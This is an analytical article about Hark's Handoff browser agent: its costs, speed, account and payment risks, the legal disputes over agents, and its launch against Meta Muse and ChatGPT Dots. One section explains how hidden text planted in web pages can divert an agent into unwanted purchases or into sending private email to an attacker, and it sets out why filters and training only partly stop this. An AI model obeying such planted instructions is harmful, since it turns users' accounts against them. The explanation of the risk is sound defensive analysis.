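With b = 6,000 and s = 2,000, a 20-step errand uses 500,000 input tokens, as in the example above, and a 40-step errand uses 1.8 million. Doubling the steps therefore more than triples the cost. Developers can limit this growth by discarding old material. Fara-7B, for instance, keeps all its earlier thoughts and actions but only the three most recent screenshots.

Caching also reduces the cost of rereading, because the company running the model stores its work on text it has already processed and charges less when that text comes up again. If 80% of the input in the 20-step errand is cached and costs a tenth of the usual price, GPT-5.5's bill falls from $2.80 to $1.00. With the same discount, Handoff's would fall to about 5 cents. But if Hark's $0.18 is an average that already includes the savings from caching, Handoff's bill stays at 11 cents, slightly more than a tenth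 of GPT-5.5's.

Failed attempts also cost money. If each attempt costs c and independently succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. Microsoft's WebTailBench figures show how this changes a comparison.

| Agent | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | $0.07 | 38.4% | $0.18 |
| Agent built on GPT-5 | $0.60 | 60.4% | $0.99 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | $1.52 | 25.7% | $5.93 |

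The GPT-5 agent cost nearly nine times as much as Fara-7B per attempt but about five and a half times as much per success. Handoff and GPT-5.5 had similar success rates on WebTailBench v2, so accounting for failures would barely change the ratio of their costs. In the 20-step example, a success would cost 17 cents with Handoff and $3.87 with GPT-5.5.

The formula is too optimistic when an agent keeps failing at the same thing. For four models that Artificial Analysis examined, 29% to 54% of the lost points were for items the model got wrong on every attempt. Paying for more attempts would not have recovered those points. Users also have to notice a failure before they can retry, and their time may cost more than the tokens. At $20 an hour, a minute spent checking an order is worth 33 cents, three times the cost of Handoff's tokens for the errand.

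Token prices also leave out the virtual computer. If it cost 12 cents an hour, it would add 2 cents to a ten-minute errand, which is less than 1% of GPT-5.5's $2.80 but nearly a fifth of Handoff's 11 cents. If the computer stayed on for an hour while the agent waited for the user to approve a payment, it would cost more than Handoff's tokens.

Prices per task vary widely, even among rivals with the same score. In the office test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 98%, but an attempt cost $0.17 with Terra and $2.90 with Opus. Browser Use paid $580.87 to run Claude Fable 5 on a different set of 100 web tasks. The model completed 80 of them, so each success cost about $7.26. The tasks are too different to rank Handoff against these models, but Terra's result shows that by December 2026 a customer could buy capable browsing from a large developer for well under a dollar a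 task. Hark's August advantage over GPT-5.5 may therefore be much smaller against newer models.

### Speed

Hark's claim that Handoff is faster than its competitors has less published support. The press release gives no times, and VentureBeat noted that Hark had measured the competitors in its own testing environment and that nobody had independently verified the results.

An agent's speed depends on how its model is run as well as on the model itself. If Hark ran its own model on nearby servers but reached its rivals' models over the internet, part of the difference in speed would come from network delays and waiting for a free processor. A company that builds on a rival's model would face those delays too, but they do not show that the model itself is slower.

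Using a faster model also speeds up the whole task by a smaller factor than it speeds up the model's part, because the agent still has to wait for pages to load. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with three seconds of loading. If the model needs six seconds to choose each action, the task takes three minutes. If it needs two seconds, the task takes one minute and 40 seconds, which is only 1.8 times as fast even though the model is three times as fast. An agent that needs fewer steps could finish first even with a slower model.

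Rivals also differ in speed. On WildClawBench, a set of 60 agent tasks from InternLM, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3.7 minutes per task and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 6.7 minutes in the same harness. An agent that averaged five minutes on those tasks would be faster than Claude Opus 4.8 but slower than GPT-5.6 Sol.

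## Accounts, payments and websites that resist agents

Once a user connects a DoorDash account to Handoff's virtual computer, DoorDash's servers handle the agent's clicks as if they came from the customer.

### What a connected account gives the agent

A delivery account usually holds home and work addresses, a phone number, a list of past orders and a saved card. An airline account may add a passport number and a balance of miles, which the agent could spend without using the card. The agent can use past orders to see which pizza the user likes, and it doesn't have to ask for an address that is already saved. But a thief could learn from the same records where the user lives and when the user will be away.

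Email gives an agent the widest reach because most websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read an inbox could in principle get into many accounts that the user never connected. According to Wong, Hark Pro suggests errands once the user has connected email and other services. *Hark Pro 亮相主打隱私保護 AI 助理可直接操作電腦* (何, 2026) lists tasks that include answering email, approving expense claims and renewing a vehicle registration. Approving an expense claim by mistake spends an employer's money, and a registration form is a statement to a public authority in the user's name.

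An API can restrict what a connected program may do, for example by letting a calendar app read appointments but not delete them. A website login rarely has such limits, so an agent that needs to order one meal can usually also change the delivery address or close the account. Lingyan Zhao, in slides for the web standards body W3C, lists this weakness among the problems with agents, along with the lack of good ways to review what an agent did and withdraw its access. *Auth for the agentic era*, a talk from the payments company Stripe, lists four open problems: what an agent may do, whom it represents, who approves its actions, and how to enforce the limits.

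Hark could set limits in its own harness, such as a spending cap or a block on password pages. To block password pages, the harness would have to recognize them on every site the agent visits, including unfamiliar ones. In its August press release, Hark does not mention such limits or explain how it stores logins.

By October, Hark had told Wong that it would never sell users' data or share it with advertisers, and that users could delete it at any time. These promises do not cover a break-in at Hark. Deleting data from Hark does not delete the shop's own records, and may not end a login session that the shop still accepts. A user who stops using Handoff would be wise to sign out of all devices on each connected site.

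何 also reports that Hark Pro does its computing on the user's device to protect privacy. This seems inconsistent with the cloud computer that Wong saw and the virtual computer described in Hark's press release. Part of the app may run locally, but the errands almost certainly pass through Hark's servers.

### Approvals and mistaken purchases

In the October demonstration, Handoff stopped for Chowdhury to confirm the payment. According to 何, Hark Pro also shows what the agent is doing in a small window, so a user can follow an errand and may spot a mistake before the last step. The demonstration involved only a purchase, so it does not show whether Handoff also pauses before it messages a job candidate or cancels a booking, which can be just as hard to undo.

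A confirmation catches mistakes only if the user reads it carefully. If Handoff got real orders right as often as its benchmark tasks, the user would see about 42 correct orders for every faulty one, and most people would stop reading the details well before the 42nd. The screen also has to show the details that could be wrong. A user who sees only "$31.40, confirm?" can't tell that the agent chose an old address. The harness can help by copying the total, address and delivery time directly from the checkout page, because a summary written by the model may repeat the model's mistake.

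If a faulty order is placed, the simplest remedy is to cancel it under the shop's cancellation policy. In the European Union, consumers can usually return online purchases within 14 days, but the law exempts flights, perishable food and hotel rooms booked for particular dates. Dinner and flights are two of the three examples in Hark's press release.

The user's bank may not help much either. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card at $50, but a use is unauthorized only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The debit card rules likewise don't treat a payment as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop that person's payments. Lawmakers wrote both rules with people in mind, so a court might have to decide how they apply to software. A bank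 would have a good argument that a customer authorized a payment by connecting an account to an agent and then pressing "confirm".

The shop delivered what somebody ordered through a valid account, so the loss falls on the user or Hark. Whether Hark has to reimburse a customer for its agent's mistake depends on its terms of service and on consumer law where the customer lives. Hark does not promise reimbursement in the press release.

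### Payment checks in Europe

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) makes it harder to fully automate payments. For most online payments, the payer's bank has to check at least two of three things: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The bank must also tie the approval to a particular amount and payee. If an agent adds a dessert after the user has approved a €24 meal order, the approval no longer covers the order.

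An agent on a remote computer can't supply the user's fingerprint or pick up the user's phone. It can fill the basket and open the payment page, but then it has to wait for the user. If the user is asleep, the tickets could sell out or the shop could end the session before morning.

The rules let a bank skip the check for a few consecutive payments of up to €30 each, and for payments to payees on the customer's trusted list. A cheap dinner might therefore go through without the check, but a flight normally would not. PSD2 does not ban agents like Handoff, and the same checks apply whether or not a customer uses one. Because Handoff already stops before payment, the main effect is a second confirmation in the bank's app.

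### Instructions from strangers

All of these safeguards depend on the agent trying to do what the user asked. An attacker can undermine this through prompt injection, which means placing text in a web page or message that the agent mistakes for instructions from its user. PYMNTS's *New AI Browsers Promise Multistep Automated Workflows* describes the concern that hidden instructions on websites could lead an agent to take harmful actions, and reports that corporate buyers are cautious for this reason.

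Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. An address form saves whatever the customer types as an address, even if it reads like a command to delete the database. A language model, however, receives the user's request and the contents of the page as tokens in one input. The harness can label the page's contents, and the developer can train the model to treat them only as information. But this separation depends on the model's training, because the software doesn't enforce it.

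A browser agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, including product descriptions, customer reviews and messages from sellers. Some of this text may be invisible to a person, because a page's structure can contain text that the browser never displays. Handoff uses both the structure and the visual appearance of a page, as Mehta reported, so it could encounter hostile text in either.

The harm such text can do depends on what the agent can access. An agent with no accounts might recommend the wrong toaster. One signed in to a shop might buy it, and one that can also read and send email might forward a private message to the attacker. People fall for tricks on websites too, but not all for the same ones. Every copy of Handoff presumably runs the same model, so text that works on one user's agent has a good chance of working on thousands of others.

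Developers measure this risk by planting attacks in test pages and counting how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. A low rate can still leave many victims. Suppose that one page in 10,000 contains an attack, that 1% of those attacks succeed, and that an errand involves 20 pages. The chance of a successful attack on one errand is about

20 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or one in 50,000. A single user might never experience one. A company whose agents ran 500,000 errands a day would have about ten a day.

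The measured rate also depends on the attacks in the test. An agent may resist every attack on a fixed list but fail against someone who can keep rewording the text until it works. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Hark's press release gives no results from a test of this kind. Its benchmark scores only measure whether the agent completes tasks on websites when no attacker is trying to divert it.

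### Defences and their gaps

An approval step can protect against prompt injection as well as the agent's own mistakes, but only if the attack leads to an action that needs approval. A user who reads the approval screen could stop an unwanted purchase. The agent could still leak private information by typing it into a search box or opening a web address that contains it, because developers can hardly ask users to approve every click.

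Filters check pages before the model acts on them, often with a second, smaller model that looks for text resembling instructions. Attacks are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. The 500,000 daily errands in the earlier example would involve 10 million pages. If one page in 10,000 is hostile, a filter that catches 95% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 950 of the 1,000 hostile pages and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Roughly 18% of errands would contain at least one false alarm, so stopping the agent each time would make it very annoying to use. Loosening the filter reduces the interruptions but lets more attacks through.

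Developers can also train the model to resist attacks by including them in its training tasks and rewarding it for continuing the user's task. This adds no interruptions. But the training covers only the kinds of attack the developer thought of, and a model that becomes too cautious may ignore text it should follow, such as a shop's note that customers must enter a flat number.

Nous Research gives its Hermes agent a tool that fills in saved logins, card details and security codes without putting them into the model's conversation, so the model cannot reveal them. The tool has to check that the page belongs to the real bank or shop, because otherwise an attacker could get it to fill in a copy of the login page. As with OpenAI's cloud browser, the account is still exposed after login.

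Combining defences helps, but by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and 1% of attacks succeed against the model, only 0.05% would get past both, assuming the failures are independent. But text that looks harmless enough to pass the filter may also be more likely to work on the model.

### What the separate computer protects

Isolation limits the damage from an attack that gets past the other defences. Giving an app broad access to a computer instead can be very risky. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* warns that an app with this permission on a Mac can read, change, delete and export all of the user's files, including messages, emails and photos, without asking. A second permission can let an app control the whole Mac and record every keystroke. From macOS 27.3, users can restrict some apps to particular folders or programs. Miller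 (2026), in *Apple says it’s tightening macOS privacy controls*, links the change to the growing number of AI agents that request full access.

An attacker who took control of Handoff's remote browser could use the connected accounts but could not reach the files on the user's laptop.

Running separate errands on separate virtual computers would help more. An agent comparing hotels on ten unfamiliar sites does not need the user's email. If Hark ran the comparison on a machine with no logins and then made the booking on another, a hostile hotel page would have little to steal. The result still has to pass from the first machine to the second and could carry hostile text, but a name, a date and a price are much easier to check than a whole web page. Hark does not describe in its press release how it divides up errands.

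When Hark brought the assistant to the Mac at the end of October, Vargas thought the account permissions deserved a closer look. Until outsiders have tested those permissions, a cautious user could start with accounts where the assistant can do little harm, such as a delivery account whose card has a low limit, and leave email disconnected.

### How websites keep agents out

Websites may block an agent even if it follows its instructions perfectly. They can recognize automated visitors by their network address, details of the browser, or clicks that are too fast and regular for a person. They can then show a CAPTCHA, send a code to the customer's phone, slow the connection or refuse it. An agent like Handoff is at a disadvantage because its visits come from a company's servers rather than a home or mobile connection. If a website blocked Hark's range of addresses, it would stop every user's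 agent at once.

Site owners have good reason to defend against automated visitors, which buy up concert tickets, test stolen cards and try out leaked passwords. If Handoff logs in from an unfamiliar server and orders a gift to a new address, its activity looks much like that of a thief using someone else's account.

Agents also threaten some sites' income. Zhao points out in the slides that advertising funds much of the web by selling human attention, which agents don't provide. A shop that charges brands for top placement in its search results earns less if the customer never looks at the results. Zhao mentions charging agents for access instead. The internet company Cloudflare offers a system that bills automated visitors for each page, and web standards have long reserved the response code 402 for "payment required".

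A developer can have its agent identify itself or make it look like an ordinary browser. If the agent identifies itself, a site can admit it on the site's own terms, but can also block it easily. Disguising the agent gets past some blocks, but loses the site's trust and may lead to a lawsuit. Zhao suggests giving the agent a digital pass limited to a task and a time. In the slides' example, an agent may use one resource for five minutes to do one job. The site would check what the agent is allowed to do and on whose behalf, and would no longer need to establish that the visitor is human. Such a pass would also help with the problem of unlimited logins, but only if site owners accept it, and a shop that wants no agents at all has little reason to.

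### Amazon against Perplexity

The main court case on these questions concerns Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon in a customer's account. Amazon and Perplexity have fought over this in public since November 2025, as Campbell (2026) notes in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

Amazon sued, arguing that Perplexity had no permission to send an agent into Amazon customers' accounts and had disguised Comet's visits as those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer, and that Amazon wanted shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements.

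Amazon initially won a preliminary injunction in March 2026 that barred Perplexity's shopping tools from its site, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). This kind of court order applies while a case is still going on, and a company normally has to show that it is likely to win the case to get one.

On August 4, the day before Hark announced Handoff, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Perplexity's Comet. It found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Comet "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, as Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The judges also thought that a ban "would impair consumer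 choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the court left the August ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Both decisions concern only the temporary ban. The lawsuit itself was continuing after the first decision, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

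The ruling helps Hark, but it may protect Handoff less than it protects Comet. Comet is a browser on the customer's own computer, so it is natural to treat the customer as the visitor. Handoff's browser runs on Hark's machines, so a shop could argue that Hark is connecting to its servers. An earlier decision by the same court, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), would support that argument. The Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept using Facebook members' accounts, with the members' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. Hark could reply that Handoff, like Comet, acts only when a user asks it to, and that the browser's location doesn't change who is shopping.

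### LinkedIn and its terms

Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agents. That somewhat overstates a preliminary ruling by one regional appeals court, and a website owner does not need a statute to install a CAPTCHA or close an account. Owners can also rely on contract law, because customers agree to terms of service when they sign up.

Hark's press release advertises Handoff for "researching candidates, messaging and recruiting" on LinkedIn. LinkedIn's user agreement has long forbidden members to access the service or send messages with bots or other automated methods that it has not authorized. Hark announced no agreement with LinkedIn in the press release. Without one, a recruiter who used Handoff to message 50 candidates would probably be breaking LinkedIn's terms.

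LinkedIn has enforced its terms in court after years of litigation with hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from public profiles. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit found that collecting the data probably did not violate the federal hacking law. But later that year, a lower court held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

LinkedIn is unlikely to sue an individual recruiter, because it can restrict or close the recruiter's account instead. Hark would then lose at most one subscriber, but the recruiter could lose years of contacts and conversations.

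## From research preview to Hark Pro

In August 2026, people who wanted to use Handoff could only join Hark's waitlist and apply for a beta test. Hark promised in its press release that "anyone can try Handoff later this summer", when it planned to release the first version of a wider software platform. The release came about two weeks into autumn. That is a short delay for a first product, but Meta and OpenAI had both released agents in September, so Hark entered a more crowded market than it would have in August.

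### The October release

On October 4, Adcock offered a paid plan for free to the first 100,000 people who signed up. At full price, 100,000 subscriptions to the cheaper plan would bring in $2 million a month. The offer probably cost Hark much less, since few of those people would otherwise have paid and many would hardly use the extra allowance. It also makes early subscriber counts a poor measure of how many people think the product is worth its price.

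Hark Pro came out two days later on the web, iOS and Android. Anyone can use it free, and according to Wong, subscribers get twice the free allowance for $20 a month or ten times the allowance for $100. Each extra allowance therefore costs $20 on the smaller plan and about $11 on the larger one. The $100 plan is better value for someone who runs many errands, but they have to use the free version for a while to learn how far an allowance goes.

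Handoff's low running cost matters a great deal because Hark gives the product away. By Hark's figures, the 20-step errand priced earlier used about 11 cents of tokens, plus perhaps 2 cents for the virtual computer. At that cost, a $20 subscription would cover about 150 errands a month, or five a day. The same errand on GPT-5.5 would cost $2.82 at OpenAI's list price, so the subscription would cover seven a month. Caching would raise that to about 20, or fewer than one a day. A startup paying OpenAI those prices would have to set tight usage limits or lose money on its regular customers.

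Free users bring in no revenue to cover even the lower cost. If a million of them each ran ten such errands a month, Hark would spend about $1.3 million a month. The company had raised about $800 million and could afford this, but only if enough of those users eventually subscribe.

The Mac version arrived at the end of October. Vargas describes the same arrangement of free use with paid plans that raise the limits. He also mentions regional restrictions on memory, which lets the assistant learn about a user over time. Someone in a restricted region could still order dinner, but might have to repeat a food allergy or a preferred airline with each request.

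### What Hark built around Handoff

Handoff is one part of Hark Pro. The home screen has a text box, which Hark calls the composer. When a request typed there needs a website, Hark Pro starts Handoff. Wong uses "Handoff" to mean the cloud computer, whereas in August Hark used it for the whole agent.

A stack of cards with suggested errands sits to the left of the composer. Once the user has connected email and other services, the cards might include offers to check in for a flight or upload receipts to Ramp, an expense management service for companies. The same side of the screen has panels, small displays of information that Hark Pro selects from what it has learned about the user. Wong had seen similar suggestions from Google, Apple and Samsung and called the idea "nothing revolutionary", though he thought Hark's layout felt more like an operating system.

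Cards based on emails require the agent to work out whether anyone wants a task done, an ability that Hark's published scores do not measure because every task on Online-Mind2Web begins with an instruction. If a colleague has already dealt with the receipts by telephone, an assistant that reads only the inbox may still suggest uploading them. A user can easily dismiss one bad suggestion, but would soon stop reading the cards if most of them were bad.

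Hark's most ambitious example is planning a trip to the cinema. The company says Hark Pro will find good seats, look into parking, offer to reserve a space at the nearest garage and send the entry code, taking each step when the user needs it. Wong could not confirm that it works. The errand involves at least two businesses and probably two payments, and the parking reservation depends on the cinema booking. If the film is sold out and the agent picks a later showing, it also has to change the parking hours.

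### The Filet-O-Fish order

The fullest published account of Handoff at work describes a short demonstration that Chowdhury gave Wong over a video call. Chowdhury asked Handoff to order a McDonald's Filet-O-Fish through DoorDash. It clicked through the website for several minutes and checked the payment details, leaving only the final confirmation for Chowdhury.

When Wong objected that ordering by hand would have been quicker, Chowdhury pointed out that he had been talking to Wong and running the demonstration while Handoff worked.

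Wong was thinking of the time until the order is placed, and Chowdhury of the time the customer has to spend paying attention. Suppose an order takes two minutes by hand, while with an agent the user spends 20 seconds making the request and another 20 approving it. The user saves 80 seconds of attention, even if the agent takes six minutes. If a failed order takes the user three extra minutes to notice and fix, the average saving disappears once about 44% of orders fail. Handoff appears to fail less often than that, based on its benchmark scores.

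Saving eighty seconds is still a small benefit for connecting a DoorDash account to a new company's servers. Customers may also care more about when the food arrives than how long it takes to order, and an order awaiting approval won't be placed if the customer misses the notification.

The agent would save more time on Chowdhury's other example, the search for a dentist. If the search took half an hour by hand and three minutes to delegate and review, the user would save 27 minutes. The agent could also do all the reading without booking anything, so a mistake would be easier to correct than a wrong order.

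The demonstration shows only that the released product could take a plain request as far as the payment step on a real site. Hark's head of design chose the task, and ordering a named sandwich from a named chain left the agent little to decide. It was an easier errand than the bouquet in the August video, where the florist had to choose some of the flowers. Chowdhury described the dentist search but did not demonstrate it.

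### Where the errands run

Wong and Vargas write that errands run in Hark's cloud, while 何 reports that they run on the user's own device. The release dates support Wong and Vargas's account. On the day 何's article appeared, Hark Pro had no Mac version, only a website and two phone apps. A web page cannot control other programs on a computer, and Apple does not let one iPhone app operate another, so the product could hardly have worked as 何 describes. 何, or the article's source, may have misunderstood the claim that Handoff has its own computer.

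### Reviews and user numbers

There was still little independent experience with Handoff in early December, two months after the release. Wong wrote his article before connecting his own accounts, so he reported on a demonstration rather than his own test.

Jeremy Caplan, who writes the newsletter Wonder Tools, used Hark in a trial of 12 agents in late October, which he describes in *How I’m Using AI Agents* (Caplan, 2026). He relies on Thine but also likes three others, including Hark. He reports that in one week his agents researched and booked train tickets, briefed him on overnight emails and found an important contract he had overlooked. He credits these results to the agents as a group, so they do not show what Handoff did. His approval is still a good sign for Hark, since he had many alternatives to compare it with, but measuring how often Handoff fails would take a record of many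 errands, including failed ones.

Hark does not appear to have published user or subscriber numbers. Adcock's offer to the first 100,000 suggests the scale the company had in mind for its launch, but does not show how many people accepted.

### Muse and Dots

Meta released Muse, its personal agent, in the United States on September 8, four weeks before Hark Pro. Muse is also free, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, according to IT168's *Meta推出个人AI代理Muse* (2026). OpenAI released its agents, called Dots, in September, at first only to people on its more expensive plans. It opened them to $20 subscribers on December 2, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

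| Product | First release | Free version | Paid access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hark Pro | October 6 | Yes | $20 or $100 a month |
| Meta Muse | September 8 | Yes | $20 or $100 a month |
| ChatGPT Dots | September | No | From $20 a month since December 2 |

Hark therefore had no known price advantage over Muse, though no one has yet compared how many errands each allowance covers. It did undercut Dots for people who wanted to try an agent for free. But the many people who subscribe to ChatGPT for other reasons have had an agent at no extra charge since December.

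Muse reached far more people. It was downloaded millions of times in less than a month, according to *爆紅 Muse 人工智能代理 背後正在記錄你的人際關係* (arthur, 2026). On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is a hundred times the number of free plans Adcock offered. Some of those people probably tried Muse once and left, so it must have fewer regular users. People could talk to Muse on the web, in its phone apps and inside WhatsApp, which gave Meta an advantage no startup could match.

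Muse works much like Handoff. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud and asks for approval before it sends an email or pays for something. It connects directly to a service where Meta has built a connection, or through an API if the service offers one and the user supplies the login details. Otherwise it uses a built-in browser. Hark describes Handoff as a separate computer that can use sites with no API, which also describes Muse, a free product from Meta, a much larger company.

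Meta handles payments more elaborately than Hark did in its DoorDash demonstration. IT168 reports that Muse pays through Stripe's Link service with a single-use virtual card number, and that buyers can return purchases, no questions asked. If a shop leaked the card number, a thief could not reuse it. The return guarantee would also help with mistaken orders, for which Hark offered no remedy in its August press release.

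Hark's strongest argument against Muse is trust. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising system, which is close to Hark's own promise, but Meta earns most of its money from advertising and paid a $5 billion fine over privacy in 2019. According to arthur, an independent researcher who studied Muse's instructions found that it keeps a file on each person in the user's life and updates it every hour. An assistant needs some such record to know who "my sister" is, and Hark Pro presumably keeps one too. Hark has no advertising business that could use this data, but it also has a much shorter track record of protecting data.

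Despite its size, Muse has the usual problems of a browser agent. *Meta個人AI代理Muse登場 助理日常瑣事兼顧安全與挑戰* (何, 2026) cites a CNN test in which Muse recommended a place for a date that had closed years earlier. Amazon and Adidas had restricted some of its shopping, and Target was blocking automated clicks at the checkout. In August, Hark named Target as one of the shops whose sites Handoff could navigate. If Target's block covers all agents, Handoff may be able to fill a basket there but have to leave the purchase to the user.

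Reviewers mostly compared the two big companies' products with each other. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) compares how much of a person's life each can access, including emails, logins and calendar events. Radochia had found the AI tools on his phone useless, but these agents won him over, and he decided to keep Muse for now (*I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, 2026). Neither headline comparison includes Hark. Wong, who did cover it, assumed most of his readers had never heard of the company.

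### The device planned for 2027

Hark has always presented its software as preparation for hardware. In the August press release, it called Handoff "a critical step" toward consumer electronics designed around personalized AI, and said its first device was in development. 何's October report on Hark Pro gives 2027 as the planned release year, later than the company's March plan suggested, so the schedule probably slipped or was vague from the start.

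Hark has not said what the device will be, but Handoff would suit a small one because the browser runs on Hark's servers. The device would only have to take a request, send it and show the result, so it would not need a large screen or a fast processor for the errand itself. Approval would be harder on a small device. A customer with a phone can check the address, total and delivery time at a glance, but a device without a screen would have to read them aloud, and people may say yes before it has finished. Hark could send approval requests to the user's phone, though buyers might then ask why they need the second device.

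Meta may bring Muse to a device before Hark releases its first one. Meta already sells AI glasses and plans to add Muse to them, according to IT168, while Hark still has to design, manufacture and sell its hardware.
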